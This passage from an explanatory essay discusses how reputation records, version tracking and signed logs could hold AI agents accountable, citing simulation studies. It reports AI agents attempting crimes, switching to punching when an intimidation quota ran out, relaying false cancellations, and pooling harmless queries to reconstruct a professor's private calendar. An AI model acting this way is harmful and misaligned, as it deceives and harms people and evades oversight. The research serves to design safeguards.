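Ng and Shen cite experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on games in which players could pay to punish free riders. Conventional language models kept contributing 69% to 94% of the time, but reasoning models only 27% to 63%. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no relation between the amount of punishment an agent received and the amount it gave out in the next round. That suggests little retaliation, unlike in the simulated town, but it does not show whether punished agents contributed more.

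Preventing the act avoids these uncertainties. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues set the software to block all four criminal actions, agents attempted 124 crimes across eight runs and none succeeded. This supports Hu and colleagues' case for limits set in advance, but only for actions that software can recognise. The town's rules could not detect whether a permitted message was misleading. In one run with a quota for each type of crime, agents used up their quota for intimidation and switched to punching.

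### Attaching the record to something else

A record can follow the operator, who remains when the model changes and can respond to a loss. This suits evidence about refunds, security and honest descriptions. However, a good operator may release a bad agent, and a single score for the operator would hide the difference. Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run. These could hold property and sign contracts, so there would be one lasting party to sue even as the collection of software changed.

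A reputation record can instead follow a verified configuration. Cryptographic proofs could show that an agent is still running the approved configuration without revealing its details. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how finely to define a configuration is hard. If every new memory counts as a change, an agent that remembers its customers loses its reputation after each conversation, but if only a change of model counts, the operator can rewrite the agent's instructions and keep the record.

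One compromise is to attach evidence to a particular version of an agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a new model behind an existing listing should cancel the earlier evidence and require new checks, and that evidence should also expire with age. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the changes that normally cancel an agent's profile, including riskier kinds of action, the removal of an important safeguard, new ways of delegating work, and a change of model that could alter the tested behaviour. A major change to a platform shared by many agents cancels all their profiles.

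Cancelling everything may discard useful evidence, so a client could instead give the old record less weight. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to what an agent can really do. Suppose Penny's new model follows the rules only 40% of the time. The table shows what happens to Penny's Beta score, on average, if clients keep all, 5% or none of the evidence from its 200 good orders:

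| Weight of old evidence | Score just after the change | Orders until the score falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.995 | 199 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 9 |
| 0% | 0.5 | already below |

If Penny kept its full record after the model changed, it could break the rules about 119 times before its score fell below 0.7. If the record were completely reset, a new model as reliable as the old one would need eight good orders in a row to reach 0.9. How much weight to give the old record depends on how similar the two versions are, which clients can rarely judge without tests.

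Resetting ratings after an update also gives operators an incentive to game the system. The operator of a bad agent can make a trivial change to erase its ratings and start again, so bad ratings should continue to count against the operator. If good ratings are erased too, the operator of a trusted agent has a reason to hide updates or postpone a security fix. Version records therefore need some independent way to detect changes.

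### Records that no single party controls

Whoever keeps the record may cheat, whatever the record follows. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the town and kept the only log. An honest host prevented every crime, but a cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other organisations' agents.

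In other runs, each organisation checked every signed action itself, and an action took effect only if the organisations other than the actor's accepted it. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers had expected this because the protocol, which they designed themselves, rules out those particular cheats. Nobody in the simulation attacked the protocol or colluded with another organisation. The agents' behaviour was harder to predict. Agents facing the dishonest host complained more on the second day than on the first, and none proposed removing any of the host's agents.

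*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared infrastructure for agents that work for different people. Each agent would sign its messages so that the recipient could verify the sender and the person or organisation behind it. Both sides would keep signed records of their conversations, and any later alteration would be detectable. After a complaint, institutions could inspect the records and revoke an agent's access, and other agents' firewalls would then enforce the ban.

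Chugh and colleagues did not test this system, but their experiments show why it might be needed. They had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students. In one test, an agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, this worked every time. The models refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information that their owners had presented as fact. A signed record would show which owner's agent had sent the claim, even if that owner had since replaced the model.

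In another test, five students' agents each asked about the professor's free time on a different weekday, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's calendar. Each request looked harmless, and only someone who could compare the conversations would have noticed the pattern. Investigators would therefore need access to several people's private records, which also creates a privacy risk.

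Revoking access works even on an agent that remembers nothing, as long as its owner cannot easily return under another identity. Chugh and colleagues leave open who would write the rules and decide the penalties. Signed records would expose an invented message but could not settle a dispute about what the sender knew or intended.
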